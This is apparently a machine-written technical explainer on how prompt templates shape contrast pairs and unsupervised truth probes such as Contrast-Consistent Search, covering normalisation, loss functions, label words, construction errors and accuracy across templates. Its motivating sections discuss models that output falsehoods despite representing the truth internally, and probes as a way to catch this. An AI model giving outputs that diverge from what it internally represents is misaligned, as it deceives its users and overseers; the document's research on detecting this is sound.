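# Prompt templates for contrast pairs and their effect on truth probes

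## Contrast pairs and the probes trained on them

A truth probe is a small classifier used to predict, from a language model's internal state, whether a piece of text is true or false. Some truth probes are trained on statements that people have labeled true or false, while others are trained on unlabeled contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two copies of the same question that end in opposite answers. The fixed wording around the question strongly affects what a probe trained on contrast pairs learns.

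Take a film review that consists of one sentence, "I loved this movie." Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the work that introduced the unsupervised method, turn it into a pair like this:

- First text: Q: Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative? A: positive
- Second text: the same words, with "negative" at the end instead of "positive".

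The first text makes a true claim about the review and the second makes a false one. The probe is trained without labels showing which is true. The method relies only on exactly one of the two being true, which the construction of the pair guarantees.

The first text of a pair is called x+ and the second x-. The choice of answer for x+ is a convention, and Burns and colleagues vary it. x+ ends in "positive" in their worked example but in "negative" in their list of wordings for film reviews. The template is the text that stays the same from one review to the next, with one slot for the example and one for the answer. The word in the answer slot is the label word.

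### Why read activations rather than answers

The obvious way to find out whether a model classifies a review as positive is to give it a zero-shot prompt (one without solved examples) that states the task and ends just before the answer. One then checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "positive" or "negative".

Burns and colleagues distrust a model's output because training does not reward truth as such. A model that imitates human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot optimised for engagement may learn to produce compelling falsehoods, and if human raters judge its answers, a model may learn errors that the raters cannot catch. They argue that larger models will probably have the same problem, since it comes from the training objective. But truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may well represent it internally even when its output is false.

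There is some evidence that probes can recover the truth when a model's output is false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), trained models to output falsehoods in certain contexts and found that probes on the middle layers generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones. Burns and colleagues used a cruder method, putting a string of absurd answers to unrelated questions in front of each prompt. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as the absurd one. The drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and have little to do with the model knowing better than it answers.

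In ordinary settings the gap between probe and output is smaller. The talk *Cognitive Dissonance*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives 70% accuracy for a model's outputs and 75% for a probe as a common finding. One possible interpretation is that the model represents the truth internally but outputs something false on about 5% of examples. The gap could also arise because the probe, unlike the model's output, was trained on the task at hand.

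A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer computes a vector called the activation, often with thousands of entries. *How well do truth probes generalise?* defines a linear probe as another vector of the same length. Applying the probe means taking its dot product with the activation, and a larger result means "more likely true". This does not change the language model.

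Researchers usually read the activation at the last token, because in most of these texts the final word determines whether the whole is true. The two texts about the film review, for example, are identical up to "A:". There is less agreement about which layer to read. Burns and colleagues read the last layer by default, although middle layers worked better for UnifiedQA and for T5, another of their models.

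### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on a set of questions without their answers. The probe can then answer new questions.

Each question gives two texts, x+ and x-, with different candidate answers. Running both through the model produces the activations φ(x+) and φ(x-). If the activations come from the encoder of an encoder-decoder model, the encoder's input must include the candidate answer. Otherwise the encoder receives the same input twice and the pair contains no contrast.

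**Normalisation.** The two activations differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and one is true while the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest. To remove the first, one averages the activations of all x+ texts, calls the result μ+, does the same for all x- texts to get μ-, and subtracts:

φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+

φ̃(x-) = φ(x-) − μ-

Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they consider this less essential than subtracting the averages. Without the subtraction, a probe could satisfy the whole training objective by giving probability 1 to every text that ends in "positive" and 0 to every text that ends in "negative", regardless of the review. After the subtraction, any linear score averages zero over both the x+ texts and the x- texts, so this shortcut no longer works.

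The subtraction assumes that each answer is right about equally often. If every x+ in the training set were true, μ+ and μ- would contain the effects of both truth and the label word, and subtracting them should remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a more recent model, Llama 3.1, and deliberately used unbalanced sets of solutions to school maths problems. Training only on correct solutions made the probes clearly worse, as one would expect, but training only on incorrect solutions left them as good as before or better. This surprised the researchers, and they do not explain it.

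**The probe.** The probe turns a normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the probe's direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive numbers to nearly 1. Training adjusts only θ and b. We interpret p(x) as the probability that the text x is true.

**The two losses.** A loss is a penalty that training tries to make small. CCS adds two of them for each pair and averages over all pairs. The consistency loss demands that the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its opposite:

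consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x-))]²

The confidence loss demands that at least one of the two texts get a probability close to zero:

confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x-)}²

Suppose the probe gives the "positive" version of the film review a probability of 0.9 and the "negative" version 0.2. The two add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the two is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The table compares this pair with others.

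| p(x+) | p(x-) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each loss alone has a degenerate solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text minimizes the consistency loss, and one that outputs 0 for every text minimizes the confidence loss, but neither can distinguish one text from another. Using the two losses together rules out both solutions.

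The table also shows that, among probes that output a constant, 0.4 has a lower loss than 0.5, because the confidence loss falls as the output nears 0 but not as it nears 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, saw no reason to favor low values and used a symmetric version, which takes the smallest of p(x+), p(x-), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x-). For the film review that smallest value is 0.1, and the confidence loss drops from 0.04 to 0.01. They also proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the minimum CCS loss, so a low loss does not by itself show that the probe has found truth.

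To predict the answer, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the review is positive, p(x+) and 1 − p(x-), since they may not agree exactly. For the film review, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. CCS predicts the answer in x+ when the average is above 0.5, as it is here.

Training does not determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". The mirror image of the probe, which gives 0.1 where the original gave 0.9 and 0.8 where it gave 0.2, has the same symmetric loss but predicts 0.15 instead of 0.85. Researchers therefore have to choose which direction counts as "true". Burns and colleagues score the test set both ways and keep the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues do much the same with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Both approaches use correct labels, which adds a little supervision to an otherwise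 unsupervised method, and neither allows a probe to appear to do worse than chance.

In principle, logic can identify the probe's "false" side without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides of the probe, one of them must be false, so the statement joining them with "and" is false too. The side where that joint statement lands is the "false" side. Burns and colleagues only sketch this idea, which depends on the model handling "and" correctly. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

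### What the two losses actually do

In the original account, the probe learns mainly from the consistency loss, and the confidence loss blocks the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by training probes on Llama-2-7b activations with one loss at a time. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both losses, 81% with the confidence loss alone, and only 60% with the consistency loss alone.

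Schouten and Bloem tested whether the consistency loss would work alone if the probe were protected from the degenerate solution in some other way. A linear probe can output 0.5 everywhere either because θ shrinks to zero or because it points in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of θ at one and removed those directions from the data. The consistency loss alone then reached 58% on IMDB, no better than before.

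This explanation seems right to us as far as it goes, and it has consequences for templates. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, both x+ and x- get scores near zero, so their probabilities add up to about one and the consistency loss is low, whether or not the direction has anything to do with truth. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions, because probabilities near 0 or 1 require large scores, which occur where the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of the things that vary most in contrast-pair data, but if something else varies more, the confidence loss steers the probe towards that instead.

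CCS also depends on its random starting point. Burns and colleagues train ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, while Schouten and Bloem report all 30 of their runs. On IMDB, with the probe reading the answer token, every run ended at about the same accuracy. But on SNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. Anyone comparing two templates on such a dataset could easily mistake variation between random starting points for an effect of the wording.

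### Simpler methods, a ceiling and a floor

Burns and colleagues also tried the principal-component method, which has no special loss function. For each pair, it subtracts the normalised activation of x- from that of x+, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Pairs on one side of zero along this direction form one group, and pairs on the other side form the second. Like CCS, the method needs a sign choice. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters by distance.

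The principal-component method is almost as accurate as CCS. Across ten datasets and five models, all of them now old, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the principal-component method 70.1%. The models' own zero-shot answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for any bias towards one answer. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) used slightly lower figures for the principal-component method, found that it reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance.

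The algebra makes this less of a coincidence. Write s+ and s- for the scores of the two texts along some direction. After normalisation both average zero, and the variance of their difference is

Var(s+ − s-) = E[(s+)²] + E[(s-)²] − 2E[s+ s-]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term adds to the total when s+ and s- have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. So a direction of high variance in the differences already has roughly the properties that CCS asks for.

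The equivalence does not always hold. Schouten and Bloem also read activations one token later, at a full stop after the answer. There, the principal-component method still reached 87% on IMDB, but on a set of statements about which country a city lies in, it fell to 51% while CCS stayed at 98%. The activations still contained the information, since the second principal component classified the same statements with 97% accuracy, but the first component now captured some other property.

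To judge any of these numbers one needs to know how much there was to find. The usual yardstick is the supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of a probe trained with correct labels on the same activations. Burns and colleagues use logistic regression on the two activations of each pair joined end to end, and get 83.7%, some 12 points above CCS. If the ceiling is low, the activations probably do not hold the answer in a form that a linear probe can use. A high ceiling with a poor unsupervised probe points to a different trouble. Farquhar and colleagues saw this with T5 on DBpedia, a dataset that asks for the topic of a text: the unsupervised methods stayed around chance and logistic regression solved the task. (They report its accuracy on its own training data, which tends to flatter it.)

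The floor is the accuracy of a probe with random weights and no training. It can be well above 50%, because the sign choice turns any probe that does worse than chance into one that does better. And if the differences between x+ and x- lie mostly along a single direction, nearly every random direction will pick up some of them. A trained probe's accuracy of 75% means much less if random probes reach 70% on the same pairs.

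### Where the template enters

The researcher supplies the reviews and the label words, and every other token comes from the template. One of Burns and colleagues' IMDB templates ends in "the sentiment of this example is" and another in "which is the sentiment of this example?" A person would give the same answer to both, but the model computes a different activation for each because the activation at the last token depends on all the tokens before it.

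Normalisation removes part of this. Whatever a template adds equally to every text is included in the averages μ+ and μ- and is subtracted with them, provided that one computes the averages for each template separately, as Burns and colleagues do. Normalisation does not remove the interaction between the template and the review. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS can work only if the model can judge whether the text is true and actively does so while reading it. The template has to prompt the model to judge whether "positive" is the right word for a film review, because the review alone does not, and some wordings may do this better than others.

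The template also affects how strongly other properties of the text show up in the activations. This changes which directions have high variance, and both CCS and the principal-component method favour such directions. Two researchers with the same model, reviews and correct answers can therefore get different probes if one writes the template as a question and the other as an unfinished sentence.

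## How to turn a classification dataset into contrast pairs

A classification dataset is a list of texts, each labeled with a class. For example, IMDB contains film reviews labeled negative or positive. Turning such a dataset into the activations a probe trains on takes seven steps, shown below for the review "I loved this movie."

1. Reduce the task to two answers. IMDB has only two classes, so there is nothing to do. The class of this review is "positive", which one keeps for scoring and hides from the probe.
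2. Choose a template. A short one is the review followed by "Is this review positive or negative?"
3. Choose label words. With this template, "positive" and "negative" are the obvious pair.
4. Fill in both answers. The first text, x+, is "I loved this movie. Is this review positive or negative? positive". The second, x-, is the same with "negative" at the end.
5. Check the tokens. One prints the tokens of both texts, and makes sure that they match up to the answer and that nothing follows the answer.
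6. Balance the classes. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from almost every dataset, balanced the classes, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. The review thus becomes one of about 500 positive ones.
7. Extract activations. One runs both texts through the model and stores the vector at the last token of the chosen layer. If that vector has 4,096 entries, the review is now two lists of 4,096 numbers, and the 600 training pairs are two tables of 600 rows.

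Normalisation and training then proceed as for any set of contrast pairs. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for the whole sequence. One command downloads IMDB and a model, extracts the activations, trains the probes and tests them on held-out data. It also trains a supervised probe for comparison. By default, the command fits a relative of the principal-component method, so anyone who wants CCS has to select it.

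### Where the templates came from

Burns and colleagues took most of their templates from a public collection that volunteers put together to train language models on instructions, not to study probes.

*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool behind the collection. Each template is a small program that combines fixed text with slots for a dataset's fields. One template for inference datasets begins "If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that" and has a second slot for the hypothesis. A separate field in the template lists the valid answers so that software can score each one. This field is useful for contrast pairs because filling in the first valid answer gives x+ and the second gives x-.

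By January 2022 the collection had about 2,000 templates for some 170 datasets. Its guidelines required wording that a non-specialist adult could understand, and encouraged 5 to 10 differently worded templates per dataset.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used part of the collection to train T0, a model meant to cope with tasks and wordings it had not met before. They wanted variety, and encouraged contributors to write creative templates as well as formal ones. Their eleven IMDB templates are varied indeed:

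- Ten put the question or unfinished sentence after the review. One puts it first: "The following movie review expresses what sentiment?"
- Eight have "negative" and "positive" as answers. The others have "bad" and "good", "No" and "Yes", and "They didn't like it!" and "They loved it".
- One ends in "This is definitely not a", so the correct completion for a positive review is "negative review."

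A template that works for training T0 may still be a poor choice for a probe. One odd wording does little harm in a training mixture of hundreds of templates, but every contrast pair written with that template will have the same flaw.

Burns and colleagues also probed T0, but left it out of their averages because its training had covered nine of their ten datasets.

### Ten datasets, two answers each

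The ten datasets cover six kinds of task. This table gives the number of templates that Burns and colleagues list for each in their appendix.

| Dataset | Task | The two answers | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | The two classes | 13 |
| Amazon | Sentiment of a product review | The two classes | 11 |
| AG News | Topic of a news article (4 classes) | The right topic and a random wrong one | 8 |
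| DBpedia-14 | Topic of a Wikipedia text (14 classes) | The right topic and a random wrong one | 8 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | Yes and no | 11 |
| QNLI | Does a passage contain the answer to a question? | Yes and no | 5 |
| COPA | Cause or effect of an event | Two candidate sentences | 10 |
| Story Cloze | Ending of a short story | Two candidate endings | 9 |
| BoolQ | Yes-no question about a passage | Yes and no | 10 |
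| PIQA | How to do an everyday physical task | Two candidate solutions | 11 |

The main text of the same paper gives a range of 8 to 13 templates per dataset, but QNLI has only 5. The discrepancy is minor, but it means there is less evidence about how results vary across templates for QNLI than for IMDB. The appendix lists 96 templates in total, at least 71 of which come from the T0 work.

When a dataset has more than two classes, Burns and colleagues pair the right class for each text with a wrong class drawn at random. For a DBpedia text about an oak, the right class is "Plant", and the wrong one, say "Animal", comes from the other thirteen. The template lists the two in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. The answer is always "choice 1" in x+ and "choice 2" in x-.

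The random order makes about half of the x+ texts true, which normalisation needs if it is to leave truth in the activations.

Drawing a single wrong class also makes the task easier. Chance accuracy rises from about 7% to 50%, and many random alternatives are implausible, so 80% accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of how well a probe would pick one class out of fourteen.

Other datasets have a third class for undecided cases. SNLI, for example, sorts pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. If the template asks whether the second sentence is true, neither "yes" nor "no" is right for the open cases, so their contrast pairs don't have exactly one true half. One can drop these cases, or ask whether the second sentence *follows* from the first, which makes "no" the right answer for them.

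### Question or plain statement

The T0 templates for IMDB include "The sentiment expressed for the movie is" and "What is the sentiment expressed in this text?", which differ mainly in grammar.

The label word naturally completes the unfinished statement, so x+ ends in an ordinary English sentence that is true or false. After the question, the word "positive" is a claim only when read with the text before it. A truth probe is supposed to respond to claims, which is a reason to prefer the statement.

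A question template makes the task clear and can easily name the permitted answers. It also resembles the prompts developers use to train models to follow instructions. However, it needs a separator before the answer, and separators cause their own problems.

More recent work often combines the two. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues summarised their format as "Is [claim] true? Yes" for one half of the pair and "Is [claim] true? No" for the other. But most of the templates they used end in "I think this claim is", and several of these put the question "Is the given claim True or False?" right before it. For a dataset of online comments, the claim is "This comment is toxic."

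In this style, the film review would become "Review: I loved this movie. Claim: This review is positive. I think this claim is", with "true" and "false" as the two endings. The template fits any classification task, since only the claim changes. But the model must judge a statement about a statement, and "I think" introduces a speaker whose opinion might differ from the truth.

### Label words

Label words can name the class ("positive"), be generic ("yes", "true") or be indices ("choice 1"). Burns and colleagues use all three kinds but don't report a comparison that changes only the label words, so the argument for each kind is based mostly on how the method works.

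Label words that have their own meaning, such as "positive", keep the text simple. For example, "I loved this movie. The sentiment expressed for the movie is positive" needs no instructions. But these words are specific to one task.

Generic answer words such as "yes" and "no" make it easier to use a probe trained on one dataset on another. They also let you mix questions so that "yes" isn't always the correct answer for positive reviews. For example, two of the T0 templates for Amazon are "Is this product review positive?" and "Is this product review negative?" For a positive review, "yes" is correct for the first question and incorrect for the second.

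One test of whether probes depend on their label words comes from Burns and colleagues, who trained CCS on Amazon reviews alone and tested it on the other tasks, many of which have different label words. It averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2% from training on each dataset separately. They take this as evidence that the probe has learned more than features of a particular dataset or its labels. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because three of the Amazon templates already use "yes" and "no" as answers, and by default they train on all of a dataset's templates together.

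Indices solve a problem with normalisation. Suppose that the activation of x+ is roughly a sum of parts, among them a part w that comes from the label word and a part t that comes from truth. Subtracting the average removes w only if every x+ ends in the same word. If x+ ends in "Plant" for one text and "Company" for the next, w changes from text to text, and subtracting its average w̄ leaves

w − w̄

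in every activation. With fourteen class names this remainder could easily vary more than t does, and unsupervised probes favour whatever varies most. Ending every x+ in "choice 1" makes w constant again.

When the label is "choice 1", the model has to look up what choice 1 was before it can judge the answer. A weak model may know that the oak is a plant and still fail at this step. Some templates for COPA and PIQA avoid the step by putting a whole candidate sentence in the answer slot, but the label then differs in every pair, so normalisation can do little to remove its effect.

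### Naming the options

Only two of the eleven T0 templates for IMDB name both answers in the question, as in "Is this review positive or negative?" The two templates that Burns and colleagues added also name both.

Bach and colleagues found in early experiments that templates which did not state the valid answers tended to do worse. They give no figures, and their finding concerns model outputs rather than probes. Stating the valid answers helps a model that has to produce one, because the prompt then shows that "positive" is acceptable and "great" is not. A contrast pair already contains the answer, so this benefit should be smaller for a probe. Stating the options may still help by making clear that the last word is a verdict on the review.

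A prompt that names the answer options has to name one of them first, and language models can favour an option because of its position. For this reason, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) shuffle the options and repeat the prompt several times when they have a model rank a list in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*.

In contrast pairs, normalisation reduces the harm from a fixed option order. If "positive" always comes first, a bias towards the first option affects all x+ texts in much the same way, and normalisation removes the shared part. It does not remove a bias that varies with the review, such as one that is stronger when the review is hard to classify. Shuffling the order prevents that bias from always favouring the same class but adds variation of its own. With either method, both halves of a pair must use the same order.

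### The answer at the end or in the middle

In nearly all templates the answer comes last. Burns and colleagues tried the alternative once, on Amazon reviews, with the template "The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment:" and the review after it. (The wording says "movie" although these are reviews of products.)

One experiment tested whether CCS works when the model's outputs are of little use. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. It still took the activation at the last token, but that token now came from the end of the review, where the model's output has no obvious connection with the label.

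To get a zero-shot answer anyway, they subtracted the model's score for "negative" from its score for "positive" at the last token of each half of the pair, then subtracted one half's result from the other's. After they corrected for bias towards one answer, this gave 71.6% accuracy. CCS reached 93.7% on the same texts, about the same as on Amazon with the usual templates and a further-trained DeBERTa.

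So the answer need not come last, at least for this model and an easy task. The experiment covers only one template and one dataset. DeBERTa also processes text in both directions, whereas most current language models process it only from left to right. In those models, the activation at the label word cannot depend on a review that follows it, so the probe has to use the activation at a later token.

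Putting the label at the end also gives every x+ the same last token, such as "positive", so subtracting the average removes that token's effect. When the review comes last, the text may end in a full stop, an exclamation mark or a score out of ten. These differences are unrelated to truth, but they remain in the activations after the subtraction.

### Tokens and separators

A label word may be several tokens, depending on the model. The T0 templates for Amazon include the label words "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". If a model splits "dissatisfied" into "dis" and "satisfied", both halves of the pair end in the same token, and one half is longer. The probe can still work, because the activation at the final token also reflects the tokens before it, but the contrast is less direct.

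The pair "They loved it" and "They didn't like it!" is worse because the last token is "it" in one half and probably the exclamation mark in the other, and neither token indicates sentiment. Short label words that the model treats as one token avoid these problems.

Long labels also distort the comparison with zero-shot answers. Sanh and colleagues sum the log probabilities of a label's tokens, which penalizes long labels because each additional token lowers the sum. Burns and colleagues average the log probabilities instead.

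The separator between the question and the answer also depends on the model. For GPT-style models, Burns and colleagues insert a line break unless the template already ends in a space or a line break. For T5 and its relatives, they turn all line breaks into spaces. For DeBERTa and RoBERTa, they insert the special token that each model uses to mark a boundary between two texts. The same template therefore produces slightly different text for each model, so a comparison between models is also partly a comparison between separators.

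Spaces in the template also affect tokenization. Many models treat a word and the space before it as a single token, so "positive" after a space and "positive" after a line break are different tokens. If the template ends in a space and the software adds another, the model receives a sequence it has rarely seen.

For models with a separate encoder and decoder, such as T5, one must also choose which activations to read. One can give the whole text to the encoder and read its activations, or give the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder, and read the decoder's activations. Burns and colleagues tried both and kept whichever generally had the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. The choice can substantially affect accuracy. When a string of absurd answers preceded each question, CCS lost no accuracy on UnifiedQA's encoder but fell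 from 81.0% to 73.5% on its decoder. Most current models have only a decoder, so the choice doesn't arise.

### Chat formatting

Most current models are trained to hold conversations, and their input format uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Software libraries call this format a "chat template", but it is a separate layer that goes around the template containing the review.

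The natural arrangement is to put the review and the question in the user's message and the answer in the assistant's, which presents the answer as the model's own statement. Putting all three in the user's message presents the answer as someone else's claim. A model may well process the two differently, for instance if its training discouraged false statements in its output but not in its input.

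Canavan and colleagues use the first arrangement for one of their datasets, a set of computer command sequences, some of them malicious. A system message (the general instructions at the start of a conversation) explains what counts as suspicious and requires a "Yes" or "No" with no other text. The user's message gives the commands and the question, and the answer goes at the start of the assistant's message. They adapted this prompt from earlier work in which the model reasoned step by step before answering, but removed the reasoning. Contrast pairs practically require removing it, because reasoning varies in length and content between examples and would often reveal the answer.

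The experiment used the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no conversational training. Chat markers probably mean much less for these models, so the results show little about how chat formatting affects probes on conversational models.

When applying the wrapper, some libraries add a default system message to every text unless the user switches it off. They may also close the assistant's message with an end marker, which then replaces the answer as the last token. Schouten and Bloem's experiment with a full stop after the answer showed how much a shift of one token can matter, at least for the principal-component method.

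### From pairs to rankings

The same idea extends to rankings. Stoehr and colleagues start by pairing questions such as "Is Canada larger than China?" with the answers "Yes" and "No". A list of eight countries yields 28 such comparisons, or 56 counting both orders, so one list can supply a whole training set.

However, the number of texts grows with the square of the list's length, so they also tried giving each country its own statement, of the form "The size of China is", followed by a blank to fill. The model processes each statement once, and only the loss function compares the countries. These probes ranked items better than prompting did with small versions of DeBERTa and GPT-2, both now old, and at least as well with the larger MPT-7B.

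### Errors in construction

Most errors in building contrast pairs produce no error message. The probe trains normally and reports an accuracy.

**Unbalanced labels.** Suppose that truth shifts an activation by t in one direction and falsehood shifts it by t in the other. If a share p of the x+ texts is true, the variance that truth contributes is

4p(1 − p)t²

The variance due to truth is t² when half of the x+ texts are true, 0.36t² when 90% are, and 0.04t² when 99% are. The variance due to other properties stays the same and overtakes it. Labelling a small sample by hand can reveal the imbalance, because far more than half of the x+ texts will be true. There is no reliable way to detect it without labels, and it is severe in many real tasks. When 99% or all of the command sequences in the training set were harmless, no unsupervised method that Canavan and colleagues tried achieved an AUROC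 above 0.75.

Writing the classes as choice 1 and choice 2 in random order would make half of the x+ texts true again. But "harmless" would still be the right choice 99% of the time, so a probe that only recognises which text in each pair gives "harmless" as the answer would be highly accurate on similar data and still miss every attack.

A long review can exceed the model's token limit, in which case software usually cuts off the end of the text. If the question and answer come after the review, this removes them and makes both halves of the pair identical.

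Truncation that cuts off the label word in long reviews does more damage than losing a few examples. Suppose this happens to a fifth of the reviews, and let d be the difference that the label word makes between the two halves of an intact pair. The average difference over all pairs is 0.8d, which normalisation subtracts. Ignoring the effect of truth, the intact pairs now differ by 0.2d and the truncated ones by −0.8d, which leaves a gap of d between short and long reviews. Since the label word often has a large effect on the last token, an unsupervised probe may end up sorting reviews by length. Affected pairs have exactly equal raw activations. Shortening the review before putting it into the template prevents the error.

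The two halves of a pair can differ in more than the answer when the software makes a random choice separately for each half. For example, the PromptSource language has a function that picks a wording at random from a list. If x+ gets "film" and x- gets "movie", or if the two options appear in a different order in each half, the pair contains a second contrast. One can find such cases by removing the answer from both texts and checking whether the rest is identical.

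**Reversed labels.** With the template "This is definitely not a", the true half for a positive review contains the word "negative". Code that expects the usual order will mark the wrong half as true. Training and scoring a probe on this template alone and choosing the better of the two signs hides the error, because an accuracy of 10% becomes 90%. Applying the same probe with the same sign to all templates reveals it, because accuracy on this one falls well below 50%. The labels may also be correct and the model may have failed to account for the "not", so it is worth reading the template before deciding which is the cause.

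**Templates that give away the answer.** One T0 template for PIQA shows "a wrong solution" and asks for a corrected one. Filling it in requires the label that says which solution is wrong. This is harmless when training a model to write corrections, but in a contrast pair the text reveals that the solution shown is false, so a probe can succeed even if the model has no knowledge of the task. Burns and colleagues use eleven PIQA templates, the same number as in the T0 appendix, and do not mention leaving this one out. A sign of this leak would be much higher accuracy on one template than on the others, for weak models as well as strong ones.

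**Stray tokens.** According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an online list of corrections, part of the original CCS code wrongly added a space and an end-of-text token for GPT-J. If such a token comes after the answer, the probe reads the activation at the wrong position. Printing the last few tokens of several pairs, exactly as the model receives them, is enough to catch this.

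## How much probe accuracy varies from template to template

In the paper that introduced CCS, Burns and colleagues tested six models, all from 2019 to 2021, on ten datasets and measured how much accuracy changed when only the template changed.

A model's spread is the standard deviation of its accuracy across a dataset's templates, averaged over the ten datasets. For UnifiedQA on IMDB, for example, the standard deviation is that of 13 accuracies, one for each template. A spread of 3 points means that accuracy under a single template is typically about 3 points above or below the average for its dataset. Because each standard deviation comes from a single dataset, it does not matter that some datasets are harder than others.

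The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the spread in brackets. Calibrated zero-shot is the model's own answer with the decision threshold shifted so that each of the two answers is chosen half the time. The last row leaves out T0, which had already been trained on most of these datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Principal-component method | Supervised ceiling |
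|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 (5.7) | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 65.7 (4.9) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 (8.2) | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 77.0 (4.9) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 53.2 (5.2) | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 60.8 (3.2) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 55.4 (5.7) | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 68.3 (4.6) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 (9.6) | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 78.8 (3.0) | 89.8 (1.9) |
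| T0 | 87.9 (4.8) | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 65.3 (6.8) | 90.5 (2.1) |
| Mean without T0 | 62.8 (6.9) | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 70.1 (4.1) | 83.7 (2.4) |

If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of nine templates usually lie about three standard deviations apart. For CCS, which has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, that gap is nearly 10 points. It is 18 points for calibrated zero-shot and 7 for the supervised ceiling. CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by only 4 points on average, so the choice between two reasonable wordings can matter more than the choice between the two methods, and a comparison on a single template could put either one ahead.

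### Does CCS cut prompt sensitivity in half?

Burns and colleagues write in their abstract that CCS cuts prompt sensitivity in half, and the figures support this. The spread in accuracy across templates for CCS is 46% of the zero-shot spread and 52% of the calibrated zero-shot spread.

The reduction differs a lot between models. On UnifiedQA the spread falls from 7.1 with calibrated zero-shot to 2.7 with CCS, but on DeBERTa it falls only from 6.0 to 3.8. On T0 it rises from 2.7 to 3.3. T0 had trained on many wordings of these same tasks, which probably made its outputs less sensitive to wording.

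Little of the reduction in spread seems to come from the CCS loss itself. The principal-component method, which doesn't use that loss, has a spread a third lower than calibrated zero-shot. A variant that looks for a direction along which the pairs form two tight groups lowers it to 3.7. The supervised probe has the lowest spread. All these methods read activations from contrast pairs, and the pairs also account for most of CCS's accuracy.

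Farquhar and colleagues found a further sign that the loss makes little difference. In every case they examined, CCS and the principal-component method gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). A template that makes one method inaccurate will therefore often make the other inaccurate too.

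More training data did not reduce the spread either. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all ten datasets at once, average accuracy hardly changed and the spread rose slightly, to 3.7. On T5, the spread doubled from 3.0 to 6.0, about the same as for T5's calibrated outputs.

The main difficulty with the claim is that Burns and colleagues, by default, train one probe on all of a dataset's templates together and then test it on each. The spread of 3.2 therefore describes how evenly the probe performs across wordings it was trained on. The table does not measure the risk that a single template will produce a bad probe when used alone for training. The comparison with zero-shot prompting is also uneven, since prompting uses one template at a time and learns nothing from the others.

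Normalising each template separately also helps the probe. Doing this for a new template requires a batch of unlabeled examples written in it, because the normalisation averages over examples and a single text is not enough.

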